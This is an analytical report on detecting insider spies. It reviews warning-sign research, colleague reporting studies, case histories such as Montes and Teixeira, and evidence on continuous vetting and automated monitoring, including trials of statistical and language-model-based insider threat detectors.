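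The original finding is narrower than the slogan. Some of the conditions in the guidelines, such as having close relatives abroad, are not behaviour. The researchers also gathered the facts from published sources after the event, and did not establish that a colleague saw the problem at the time or recognised it as something to report.

The figure also counts any spy who raised a concern under at least one of thirteen guidelines. If, for example, each guideline raised a concern about 5% of innocent employees, and the concerns were independent, about half of innocent employees would have at least one. At 10%, about three-quarters would. Real problems overlap, so the true share would be lower, but nobody has published it. If half of innocent employees had at least one concern, a hit rate of 80% would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.6.

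Herbig and Wiskoff themselves wrote in the next sentence of their summary that these factors "cannot by themselves predict espionage", because such problems are common among cleared staff and espionage is rare. They added that at least six people had gone through security screening and kept their clearances while they were spying. So the 80% is accurate as a description of what later turned up in spies' lives, but not as a measure of how many spies their colleagues could have caught.

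### Looking for a sequence

Some researchers think the order in which things go wrong may distinguish a future spy better than a count of single signs. Project Slammer was the most ambitious attempt to find out what distinguishes spies. Between 1983 and 1998, American agencies interviewed convicted spies, often in prison, to learn which personality traits they had in common and which situations had influenced them. Interviewers also spoke to some of the spies' friends, relatives and co-workers, and gave many of the prisoners psychological tests.

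The results are weak evidence. Herbig and Wiskoff report that the questions interviewers asked, and how many they asked, varied from subject to subject, and that they worked under inconsistent conditions and without rigorous definitions. The agencies suspended the project. A prisoner who explains his crime years later also has reasons to flatter himself, and few interviewers could check what he said he had felt.

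Later interviews produced more detailed theories, but from very few people. The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed three convicted spies, Earl Pitts, Hanssen and Brian Regan. He concluded that an intolerable sense of failure lay beneath the wish for money, and described ten stages in a spy's career. Terence Thompson, who also interviewed convicted spies, proposed that a crisis builds up for a while, and then a small event, such as another lawyer's bill, tips the person into acting. Both accounts are plausible, but they would also fit a great many people who feel like failures or go through a crisis and never spy.

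The psychologist Eric Shaw developed the most influential version of this idea, the critical path. In this model, an insider starts with personal predispositions, such as a tendency to react badly to stress or to break rules. Personal or professional stressors then aggravate these predispositions, and the person begins to behave in ways that worry others. The person may then prepare for the act. Mitigating factors can lower the risk. In 2015, Shaw and Laura Sellers applied the model to cases of espionage, workplace violence and leaks. According to Herbig, the stressors in Shaw's work can be good events as well as bad ones, such as a promotion or the birth of a child.

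A 2006 study at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared spies with employees who had sabotaged computer systems, and found much the same elements in both. Most had predispositions that raised their risk, most had been through stressful events (including sanctions from their employer), and worrying behaviour was often observable before and during the crime. In many cases the employer had ignored or missed breaches of its rules. This finding is the strongest support here for the view that institutions fail to act. Because the study covered only offenders, it cannot show how many employees start down the same path and turn back.

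The critical path suggests that managers can sensibly use the signs to decide when to step in. A manager who sees a resentful employee go through a divorce and then start breaking rules has good reasons to do so, whatever the chance of espionage. But the sequence needs the same test as any single sign before it is used to find spies.

In 1988, an Air Force investigator named Crawford examined 23 Air Force personnel who had spied or tried to. He found no fixed characteristics from which to build a profile, and suggested that many had spied simply because an opportunity arose and were not much different from the people around them. Twenty-three cases are too few to prove that spies are ordinary, but if opportunity does explain many cases, limiting access will help employers more than studying character.

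### What first exposed them

If the signs usually gave spies away, one would expect colleagues' reports and security checks to have started most investigations. The published figures don't show whether they did, because Herbig counted every method of detection that public sources mentioned for each spy without identifying which came first. The counts for the three cohorts add up to 258 mentions.

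| Method of detection | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 83 | 32% |
| Tip | 71 | 28% |
| Confession | 24 | 9% |
| Telephone tap | 19 | 7% |
| Offer to sell information | 18 | 7% |
| Other | 43 | 17% |

Surveillance is at the top of the list, but investigators do not normally follow people at random, so in most of those cases something else must have come first. A tip is more likely to have started the case, but the count combines tips from worried spouses, colleagues and defectors. Counterintelligence officers also conceal how they found a spy to protect their sources, and some published accounts may be deliberately misleading.

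The "other" category makes up only a sixth of the mentions. It includes suspicious polygraph results, analysis of a suspect's finances and various kinds of monitoring, along with searches during unrelated criminal inquiries and documents that American forces captured in Iraq. Routine checks therefore account for roughly a sixth of the mentions at most. They seem to have exposed few known spies, though many employers hardly carried them out.

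The first lead to a spy can come from an investigation of someone else rather than from the spy's own conduct. The FBI found Bergersen through a secret search of the California home of Chi Mak, an engineer who was passing information to China. An address book there contained the name of Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer from New Orleans. Agents followed Kuo and watched him meet Bergersen. When they came to arrest Kuo, he was staying with Fondren, who became the next suspect. In another case, a raid in London turned up a disk with the planned movements of an American naval group, which helped lead investigators to Hassan Abujihaad, a former sailor. His former flatmate later described how Abujihaad had panicked at the news of an arrest in the case and destroyed his videos.

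In an earlier academic study, Stan Taylor and Daniel Snow examined how spies were caught in 139 cases from 1935 to 1996. They gave much of the credit for the rise in arrests to a 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance. Herbig and Wiskoff write that co-workers' reports led to the arrest of some American spies, while other co-workers' silence allowed spying to continue, but they don't say how often either happened.

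### Why the hit rate is still unknown

All these percentages describe only spies who were identified and whose cases became public. A sign that helps investigators catch spies will be more common among those they catch than among spies in general. For example, if 30% of spies show unexplained wealth, and investigators catch half of those but only a quarter of the others, unexplained wealth will appear in 46% of the known cases.

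Government policy affects the sample too. In 1977 the Carter administration decided to prosecute espionage aggressively, whereas earlier administrations had often avoided open trials. Some of the apparent surge in spying in the 1980s may therefore reflect more prosecutions rather than more spies. The data are also all American, and spies elsewhere may behave differently.

Most of the sources were published after an arrest, when reporters were looking for debts, affairs and odd remarks, which could inflate the hit rates. Missing information lowers them, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger. None of the four reports covers innocent colleagues, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

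A better study would begin with employees known to have passed on secrets. It would give most weight to spies exposed by a defector or a source inside a foreign service, because their discovery did not depend on signs such as spending or drinking. Researchers would compare each spy with perhaps five colleagues from the same unit who had similar rank and access in the same year. They would collect security reports, credit checks, travel declarations, personnel files and computer logs created before anyone was under suspicion. Coders who did not know which employee was the spy would then mark, for each sign, whether it was present, whether anyone noticed it and whether anyone recorded it.

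This would yield a hit rate and a false alarm rate from the same kind of evidence. The sample would still be small. If a third of 60 spies showed a sign, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a common sign from a rare one, but not to rank signs of similar strength. Secrecy need not rule such a study out, since the Pentagon has already paid for a study of espionage indicators from 1985 to 2005 that used classified files. Herbig names that study as the companion to her 2008 report.

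## Whether colleagues notice and report

The espionage database describes what spies did, but contains little about what their colleagues saw or said. A warning sign helps an employer only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Colleagues may miss the sign, notice it but explain it away, or report it to someone who doesn't write it down. Even when a record exists, it may be ignored. These problems need different remedies, since training staff to be more observant won't help if nobody reads their reports.

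Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, contrast two American spies of the 1980s. One of them, Jerry Whitworth, belonged to a spy ring in the Navy. Colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission and knew that he took classified papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

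Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, requested so many Top Secret documents that logging them became a burden on the clerk. His supervisor had caught him in a lie and wanted to get rid of him, but thought of him only as a bad employee. Then a co-worker reported seeing Pollard leave on a Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. That report led to his arrest.

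### What people say they would report

Wood and Marshall-Mies did their study for the Pentagon research centre that keeps the espionage database. They interviewed 45 security and management officials in 20 federal agencies, half of them in the Defense Department. They also held six focus groups, with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees, at two military bases and an intelligence agency.

The officials agreed that staff reported very little. Self-reports were the most common, often made just before a routine reinvestigation. Supervisors' reports came next, and co-workers hardly ever reported anyone. These were the officials' impressions, because none of the agencies kept figures.

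The focus groups did not object to reporting in principle. Supervisors said they would report security violations, foreign contacts, unexplained affluence and violence at work. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble or emotional problems, which they preferred to handle themselves. One supervisor said that with alcohol and emotional problems, "for every case that is reported, 100 are not". An employee described a colleague who reeked of alcohol in the lift. Everyone knew he was still drinking after managers had disciplined him.

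Staff were therefore roughly distinguishing signs of spying from signs of vulnerability, although the rules required them to report both. They could not see what a colleague's divorce had to do with national security. They feared retaliation, and they feared that a colleague they reported would lose a clearance and a job. Several complained that security officials never told them what had happened to their reports. One supervisor had worked up the courage to tell an investigator that a woman should not hold a clearance. Officials dismissed the concern, and the woman had a breakdown soon afterwards. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before reporting a concern again.

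The participants may have been more cooperative than most staff, because their agencies' security contacts had invited them. People also tend to say they would do the right thing. In a public opinion survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, four-fifths of respondents said they would report a co-worker who broke security rules, though half of those would first ask the person to stop.

### What they tell investigators

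Records of actual investigations are less encouraging. Wood and Marshall-Mies summarise a review of 4,721 reinvestigations at four agencies. Interviews with supervisors produced relevant information in 2% to 5% of cases, and interviews with co-workers in 1% to 3%. Interviews with former spouses did so in 16% to 29% of cases, but investigators seldom conducted them.

These low figures don't prove that colleagues were hiding anything, since most employees under review had probably done nothing worth mentioning. A second study avoids this problem because all 864 people it covers lost their clearances in fiscal year 1998. The employees themselves supplied 16% to 19% of the damaging information. Supervisors supplied 13% in military cases and 4% or 5% in civilian ones, and co-workers supplied about 1% or less.

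People are more willing to report some kinds of wrongdoing than others. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the civil service, surveyed 13,432 federal employees in 1992. Of the 281 who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35% reported it. Only 23 had seen someone take a bribe, but 78% of them reported it. Employees had some reason to fear retaliation, because two-fifths of those who reported fraud, waste or abuse said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them.

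The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, whose views Wood and Marshall-Mies also summarise, thought it unreasonable to expect co-workers to report one another's private conduct. Children learn that informing on friends is wrong, and written rules rarely overcome that lesson. He also argued that people who behave badly in one situation often behave well in another, so drinking or promiscuity is a poor indicator of readiness to spy. If he is right, pressing staff to report private troubles would damage trust and produce only weak evidence. Another scholar, Robert Giacalone, also expected little reporting, but thought clearer rules and training with examples might increase it slightly.

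### A shorter list

Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended asking staff to report less. The Pentagon would list the serious behaviours that staff must report, with examples, and supervisors would send people with lesser problems to counselling or treatment. *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers* (Wood, Crawford and Lang, 2005), from the same centre, then developed the list. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center directs employers to a guide called Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials (CORE), which is a short list of this kind.

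Many of the entries on classified material in the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Reporting the Threat* match those in Directive 5240.06. These include unauthorised copying and storage at home, which are concrete enough for a colleague to report without guessing at anyone's motives. One entry that does require such a guess is volunteering for extra duties to try to gain more access.

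There seems to be no published evidence that the shorter list increased reporting. Wood and Marshall-Mies had wanted the clearance database to record who made each report, and staff to be surveyed regularly about what they saw and did not report. Either would have provided a baseline. But in 2019 researchers at the same centre wrote that the extent of underreporting was still unknown.

That year PERSEREC, as the centre is known, also published *Enhancing Supervisor Reporting of Behaviors of Concern*, based on earlier research and interviews with experts. Supervisors still did not always recognise or report warning signs. The experts asked for clearer policy, training built around realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Focus groups had asked for much the same 16 years earlier, which suggests the short list had not solved the problem. Some experts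 also said that people who failed to report faced too few consequences.

The researchers also considered a British security body's assessment tools, which would let supervisors raise concerns early. They judged the tools unsuitable for use on everyone with a clearance but a good model for people in high-risk posts. PERSEREC (2022) later pilot-tested a tool to help supervisors identify and respond to worrying conduct.

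### Known events missing from the security record

Colleagues' reluctance is only part of the problem. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) looked at events that some part of the Defense Department already knew about. They took records of crimes, drug tests and discharges, mostly from 2014 to 2017, from five official databases and searched the department's security clearance database for matching entries. An entry counted as a match if it fell under a relevant guideline and was close enough in time to the event, usually within six months. About 95% of the 200,215 people in the sample were military personnel.

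The table uses the most generous matching rule for each kind of event.

| Event | Number | Share with a matching security entry |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 34% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 20% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 19% |
| Allegation of sexual assault | 9,523 | 19% |
| Arrest | 687 | 14% |
| Protection order | 182 | 10% |
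| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 9% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 6% |

The percentages for warrants and protection orders are calculated from the study's counts, because the 14.3% printed for both does not match those counts. The study's headline range of 65% to 99% unreported is also wider than necessary, because the 99% comes from counting only security entries made in the month before a discharge, although the misconduct may have come to light much earlier.

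The drug test results are the most telling because nobody has to notice anything or inform on a friend. The laboratory sends every positive result to the person's commander within six days, and the commander is responsible for reporting it. Yet fewer than one in ten positive results led to a matching entry within six months.

Some commanders may have dealt with the matter locally, and Dickerhoof and colleagues could not tell whether the missing entries had harmed national security. The study also covers crime and substance abuse, not foreign contacts or unusual copying. But these were the most objective events the researchers could find, so vaguer concerns probably don't reach the security record more reliably. The researchers suggested entering such events into the clearance database automatically.

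### Ana Montes

Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) leading analyst on Cuba, was a Cuban agent throughout her career there. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. She joined the DIA the following year. She passed a security reinvestigation in 1991, won a place on a programme for exceptional analysts and received an award from George Tenet, then deputy head of American intelligence.

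Her colleagues had little to notice. She spied out of conviction and lived within her salary. According to the FBI's history of the case, she never took documents home, but memorised what she read and typed it up on a laptop in the evening. A short list of reportable acts, such as unauthorised copying, would therefore have missed her.

One colleague, the DIA counterintelligence analyst Reg Brown, became suspicious of Montes anyway. In February 1996 Cuba shot down two small planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. Brown learned that Montes had arranged for a retired American admiral, just back from Havana, to brief officials the day before the shootdown. The admiral told them the Cubans had asked how Washington would react to such an attack, which made it look as if the United States had ignored a warning. Brown also heard that Montes had left the Pentagon early during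 the crisis. He told Scott Carmichael, a DIA security official, that she might be working under Cuban influence.

Carmichael interviewed Montes that November and later described what happened. She explained the meeting and said she had gone home because she was hungry, the cafeteria had closed and her allergies kept her from using the vending machines. Carmichael checked what he could. Montes had also passed a polygraph in 1994. One of her answers to him made him uneasy, but he had no evidence of espionage and closed the matter.

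The Washington Times (2003) dates the first suspicion to 1994 instead. It agrees that investigators could not prove anything and that Montes went on passing secrets.

Closing the inquiry was an understandable mistake, because Brown had only a hunch and two odd facts, both with plausible explanations. The FBI had more evidence than that against Brian Kelley, the innocent CIA officer it pursued instead of Hanssen.

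Brown's report could not identify a spy by itself, but it proved useful four years later. In 2000 Carmichael heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. He remembered Montes from the report and took his suspicions to the bureau, which eventually opened an investigation. Agents arrested her on 21 September 2001, and a court sentenced her to 25 years in prison. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General said the investigation was a model of efficiency once she had become a suspect.

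### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer technician at an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, began leaking classified information in 2022 to people he knew on Discord, an online chat service. No foreign service recruited him, but his supervisors saw the kind of behaviour that the shorter list is meant to capture.

Prosecutors later published three of the unit's internal memos. In September 2022 a supervisor saw him taking notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. In October he asked unusually specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and superiors ordered him to stop making "deep dives" into intelligence. They also offered to train him for intelligence work, but he declined. At the end of January 2023 another supervisor saw him viewing intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. He kept his access, and agents arrested him that April.

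The Air Force Inspector General reviewed the Teixeira case and released the findings in December 2023. Between them, members of his unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. A few knew most of the story but deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would "overreact". The Inspector General thought a full report from any of them would probably have led officials to restrict Teixeira's access and cut the leaks short by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

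The supervisors had a possible innocent explanation. The unit gave its technicians intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, and an eager young airman might well have wanted to know more. But this explanation became much weaker after he ignored a direct order. By then they only needed to report that he was still reading material he had been told to leave alone, without judging his character or motives.

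### Where each warning got lost

| Warning | Where it got lost |
|---|---|
| Whitworth's copying and papers at home | Seen but explained away |
| Ames's missing contact reports, found by a subordinate in Rome | Seen and understood, but kept from senior managers |
| The tip of 1989 about Ames's money | Recorded but pursued too slowly |
| The brother-in-law's report about Hanssen's cash | Reported but not centrally recorded |
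| Montes's first decade of spying | Apparently not seen |
| The colleague's suspicion of Montes in 1996 | Recorded but not pursued after the interview |
| Teixeira's notes and reading | Recorded but not pursued, with details withheld from security officials |

The subordinate in Rome and some of Teixeira's colleagues don't fit the four points neatly. They recognised the warning signs and didn't explain them away, but they told nobody who could act on them. More training in spotting the signs would have done little to change that.

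The table probably makes visible warnings look more common than they are, because cases with missed warnings attract the most interest. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* reports that only 27% of insiders who committed offences in banking and finance had drawn a supervisor's or co-worker's attention beforehand for their behaviour. Those offenders were not spies, and some may have worried colleagues who never said so. But if spies are similar, a reporting programme would miss many of them even if colleagues reported everything they noticed.

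### Whether more reporting would do harm

Critics fear that pressing people to report will produce false reports, create distrust, and drive employees to hide their problems. The earlier example of 3,000 employees shows why false reports would result. In that example, 2.4 of the 3 spies and about 150 innocent people showed the sign. If colleagues reported only a tenth of what they saw, security officials would hear about 15 innocent employees and have roughly a one-in-four chance of hearing about a spy. About 1.6% of the reports would concern a spy, the same share as if colleagues reported everything. Reports become more accurate only if colleagues choose better what to report, which is the best argument for the short list.

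Employees who hide their problems for fear of informers could do more harm than false reports, because employees disclose much more about themselves than co-workers report. In the study of lost clearances, 16% of the damaging information about enlisted personnel came from the personnel themselves. If fear of informers reduced that by a tenth, the loss would be greater than the gain from doubling what co-workers supplied.

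Nobody seems to have measured whether zero-tolerance policies discourage people from reporting themselves or others, but most officials who discussed the question with Wood and Marshall-Mies believed that they did. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet for a similar reason. PERSEREC's *Selected Reports* estimates that 50% to 80% of military personnel who need mental health support don't use it. Stigma, lack of time and other barriers may explain much of that, but it shows how many problems already stay hidden.

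However, Jeffrey Carney, an American airman who spied for East Germany, said from prison that if somebody had told a supervisor he was not coping, it would have stopped him, at least for a while. This is one prisoner's hindsight, but it supports reporting that leads to help. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that the share of federal employees who reported the wrongdoing they saw rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992. The Board thought a 1989 law protecting whistleblowers might be part of the reason. So people may report more if they feel safe, even without a wider duty to inform.

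Recent figures do not settle the argument. A PERSEREC study published in September 2024 covered 42,962 people whose security incidents were under adjudication in the 2022 fiscal year. The published summary does not break the incidents down by who reported them or show how many involved espionage. No public figures for 2025 or 2026 appear to show how many reports American agencies received from colleagues or how many led to an investigation. Agencies could calculate the predictive value of a colleague's report, which is the share of such reports that led to a confirmed case, from the records that Wood and Marshall-Mies wanted them to keep.

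## How well automated checks separate spies from other staff

Automated checks can flag an employee without a colleague or commander coming forward. American agencies use two kinds. Continuous vetting searches outside records for trouble in an employee's life, mostly debts and arrests. User activity monitoring looks for unusual behaviour on the employer's computers. Both produce alerts that a person still has to interpret.

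### How continuous vetting works

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the largest programme. *Continuous Vetting*, its guide to the process, describes how software checks clearance holders against criminal, terrorism and financial databases, credit reports, foreign travel records and public records. A match produces an alert. Staff decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, and if it is, investigators gather the facts. An adjudicator then decides what happens to the clearance. The agency may help the employee deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

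The main advantage of automated checks is that they detect problems sooner. Agencies used to reinvestigate people only once every several years. DCSA ended these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes an alert about a person with ties to known or suspected terrorists. The alert came eight years before the person's next scheduled reinvestigation and led to an arrest.

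Continuous vetting might also have helped expose Aldrich Ames, because it draws on reports of suspicious financial transactions. The Treasury's reports on his cash deposits could have prompted questions about the money years earlier if the CIA had received them promptly, though someone would still have had to doubt his explanation. Ana Montes would probably not have triggered a financial alert, because she lived within her salary.

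### What the alerts are about

About 4.18 million people were under continuous vetting in fiscal year 2025, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reports that about 948,000 of those now enrolled work for contractors. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, puts enrolment at 78% of the vetted workforce in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

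The most useful breakdown of alerts is old. ClearanceJobs Blog, which covers security clearances, reported that the Pentagon's vetting centre had received 81,260 alerts since fiscal year 2017 and had sorted about 55,600 of them by type.

| Type of concern | Alerts | Share of those sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 30,858 | 55% |
| Criminal conduct | 14,426 | 26% |
| Alcohol | 5,149 | 9% |
| Drugs | 4,204 | 8% |
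| Sexual behaviour | 813 | 1% |
| Allegiance to the United States | 183 | 0.3% |
| Personal conduct | 9 | Less than 0.1% |
| Foreign influence or foreign preference | 0 | 0% |

In its early years, the system mostly sent reviewers signs of vulnerability and almost nothing directly related to foreign intelligence. One small category, allegiance, sounds closer to espionage, but according to the blog, no case before the Pentagon's clearance appeals office had involved it in the previous four years. DCSA has since added people and sources, and no newer public breakdown seems to exist.

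Reports from people are a better source of foreign leads than automated checks. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, reported that DCSA received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in one year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, or roughly one in ten. Every report began with a possible approach to someone in the defence industry.

Continuous vetting finds things that employees have not reported. ClearanceJobs Blog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* covers part of fiscal year 2021, when vetting produced 19,000 alerts on about 14,000 contractors, or 6% of those with clearances. In 8,000 cases the contractor had not reported the matter first, although the rules required it. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money, so they were better evidence of whether people were honest about their own troubles than of whether they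 were loyal.

According to Jamison, the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter of 2026 and rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% (about 10,000) high. The figures don't show how many of the high-risk alerts involved a foreign state, and a high-risk alert could instead concern a violent crime.

Departments also seem to count alerts differently. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) includes a chart of alerts from DCSA's service, which covers millions of people, and the chart's scale ends at 180,000 a quarter. Homeland Security's half a million alerts probably include many record matches that DCSA would not count. GAO, Congress's auditor, checked clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate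 or incomplete.

*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, reports about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, an employer with 3,000 enrolled staff would get about 34 a quarter, or roughly one every two working days, and one reviewer could probably do a first assessment of each.

Across the government, though, the number of pending full investigations prompted by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. An open alert can hurt an innocent employee. In September 2026, a contractors' representative told officials that unresolved alerts had kept some people from moving to new jobs.

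### How user activity monitoring works

User activity monitoring starts with logs of what people do on the organisation's computers, such as logging in, opening files, printing and sending email. The software uses these logs to work out what is normal for each person or for a group of people with similar jobs. It then scores each person's day by how far it departs from normal. An analyst looks for an explanation for the highest scores and passes unexplained cases to an investigator.

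Some programmes add fixed rules, such as flagging employees who search a case system for their own home address. That rule could have caught Hanssen if the FBI had used the system's audit function.

The score measures only how unusual an employee's day was. A new project, a colleague's sick leave or a deadline can raise it a lot, and a spy may score low if he takes papers that cross his desk anyway. Researchers therefore need to test whether the scores help identify spies, but they have almost no recorded real cases, so they have mostly used actors or simulations.

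### Trials on real networks

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, ran one of the best-documented trials on its own network. Marcus Maloof and Gregory Stephens described it in 2007. Their system, ELICIT, looked for people who gathered information outside their duties. Some participants played malicious insiders while the rest of the staff worked as usual.

ELICIT detected 84% of the malicious activity and wrongly flagged 1.5% of users, or 23 of 1,548 people on an average day. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 56, much higher than the 16 assumed for the sign in the earlier example of 3,000 staff.

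A larger trial came out of Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales, a programme funded by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Ted Senator and colleagues, from the contractor SAIC and four universities, published the results in 2013. They had logs of about 5.5 million actions a day by about 5,500 users at a real company. A separate red team, playing the adversary, inserted malicious activity into two months of these logs without telling the researchers what to look for.

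The researchers computed more than 100 measures of each user's behaviour and tried several ways of combining them. Their best result was 0.979 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs, compared with 0.92 for ELICIT and 0.90 for the council's imaginary polygraph. Malicious user-days (one person's activity on one day) were up to 65 times as common among the 50 rated most suspicious as in the data as a whole.

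The usefulness of a factor of 65 depends on the base rate of malicious user-days. If one user-day in 1,000 were malicious, about three of the top 50 would be. An analyst could review all 50, since 50 cases in two months is about one per working day. If one in 100,000 were malicious, the top 50 would most likely contain none.

A major strength of both trials is that they included real innocent people, which makes their false alarms realistic. The simulated insiders are less convincing, because a red team follows a plan written in a few weeks and a volunteer risks nothing if the system catches him. Real spies may be more careful or more erratic, as Hanssen was when he looked himself up.

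### Forty-five alerts a day

ELICIT's false alarm rate of 1.5% would produce 45 alerts a day in a staff of 3,000. If each alert took 20 minutes to review, two analysts working eight-hour days could keep up. If each took an hour, the employer would need six analysts. If every alert needed the one-day check of property and court records described earlier, it would need 45, or one for every 67 employees.

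Few of these alerts would concern a spy. Suppose the staff includes three spies, and each does something detectable on 20 days a year. Over 250 working days, the system would produce about 11,250 false alarms and 50 true ones, so roughly one alert in 225 would be correct, even though the system is very good by the standards of this field.

The reason is that spies don't spy on most days. Even in this example, with one spy per 1,000 staff, only one user-day in 12,500 involves any spying. Three things help analysts. The same people tend to set off alerts repeatedly, so the second alert takes less time to clear. A spy active on 20 days also gives the system 20 chances to detect them, and an analyst who adds up scores over several months may notice a pattern. An employer can also raise the threshold until analysts can handle the number of alerts, but then the system will miss more spies.

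### A simulated company

Few companies will let outsiders study their employees' emails. Most research therefore uses artificial logs that CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, produced with DARPA's support. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the sizes of the two most popular versions.

| Version | Employees | Insiders | All actions | Malicious actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
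| r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 32,770,222 | 7,316 |
| r5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 79,856,664 | 10,306 |

In 2020 Duc Le and Nur Zincir-Heywood reported detecting up to 85% of malicious insiders in these data, with a false alarm rate of 0.78%. If both rates held for 3,000 real employees, including 3 spies, the system would flag 2 or 3 of the spies and about 23 innocent people. About 10% of the people flagged would then be spies, which would be an excellent predictive value.

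An earlier test by Aaron Tuor and colleagues was less encouraging. It used a version with 4,000 employees and only five insiders. Their detector, trained without examples of malicious behaviour, gave the malicious events an average score higher than 95.53% of the rest. The researchers reasonably presented this as a way to reduce analysts' work. But at that rate, in a staff of 3,000, about 134 people a day would score higher than the average malicious event.

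Success on the CERT data may not carry over to a real office, partly because insiders are much more common in the data. In version r4.2, 7% of employees are insiders, about 70 times the base rate in the example of 3,000 staff. A sign that 80% of insiders and 5% of innocent employees show would have a predictive value of 55% in the simulated company, compared with 1.6% in the example. Predictive value, which researchers call precision, is one of the numbers they quote most often.

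Overall accuracy makes a detection program look better than it is. Only about one action in 4,500 in the r4.2 dataset is malicious, so a program that never flagged anything would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

The innocent employees are also simulated and probably behave less oddly than real ones. The insiders follow a small number of scripts, so a detector trained on some of them may learn how the scriptwriters thought a spy would behave. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the data lack some kinds of log that modern organisations keep, including those from the central systems that check employees' identities at login.

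### Detectors built on language models

Since 2025 several groups have tried language models, the technology behind chatbots, as detectors. Their appeal is that they can process the content of an email as well as when it was sent, and might identify an innocent explanation that a statistical score would miss.

*DMFI* (2025) turns log entries into short sentences, for example that an employee emailed an outside address after working hours, and trains language models on both these sentences and the text of messages. It reports strong detection with "minimal false positives". *Insight-LLM* trains on simulated activity from 2010 and tests on the first half of 2011. Both systems were tested only on the two CERT versions in the table, so all the problems above apply to their results.

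Other researchers have built new test data. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models both to generate system logs, with insider activity in 1% of the messages, and to detect that activity. This avoids exposing anyone's private data, but the logs don't record any real employee's habits, so the false alarm rates are hard to trust.

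*OrgForge-IT* is more careful. An ordinary program decides what happens in a fictional company, and language models only write the text of the messages, so the researchers know exactly which events are malicious. Its scenarios require a detector to connect events across several days or several people. Its most useful finding is that some models matched others on F1, a standard score that combines precision with the hit rate, but raised too many false alarms on ordinary activity to be usable.

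Analysts also need to know why a detector flagged someone, because a reason they can check lets them clear an alert quickly. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examined explanations drawn from the internal workings of detectors trained on CERT data. In one set of tests, the first training run supported the explanation, but only one of three more runs did, each training the same model from a different random starting point. An explanation that changes with the starting point could easily mislead an investigator who already suspects someone.

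None of these five works appears to have tested a detector on the logs of a real spy. The models with reported sizes are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so stronger models may well do better. Showing this would still require realistic data, and agencies that hold the logs of convicted spies have not published a test that uses them.

### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance, joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019 and worked with its Insider Threat Division, which is responsible for catching employees who betray secrets. In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that someone had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it classified information. The sender did not "agree or align with the values of this administration", according to MCAC's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*, a notice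 from Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre.

The writer was Laatsch, who gave classified material to an FBI agent posing as a representative of the foreign government. Agents arrested Laatsch on 29 May 2025, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. His sentencing is set for 27 January 2027, according to *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* (Gokmen, 2026). The maximum sentence is life in prison.

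An FBI official said Laatsch had done "the very thing he was supposed to prevent", according to Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026). The published accounts mention no automated alert before the tip. But they don't show that the monitoring would never have caught him, because the FBI was running an operation against him from March onwards and had reason to let it continue.

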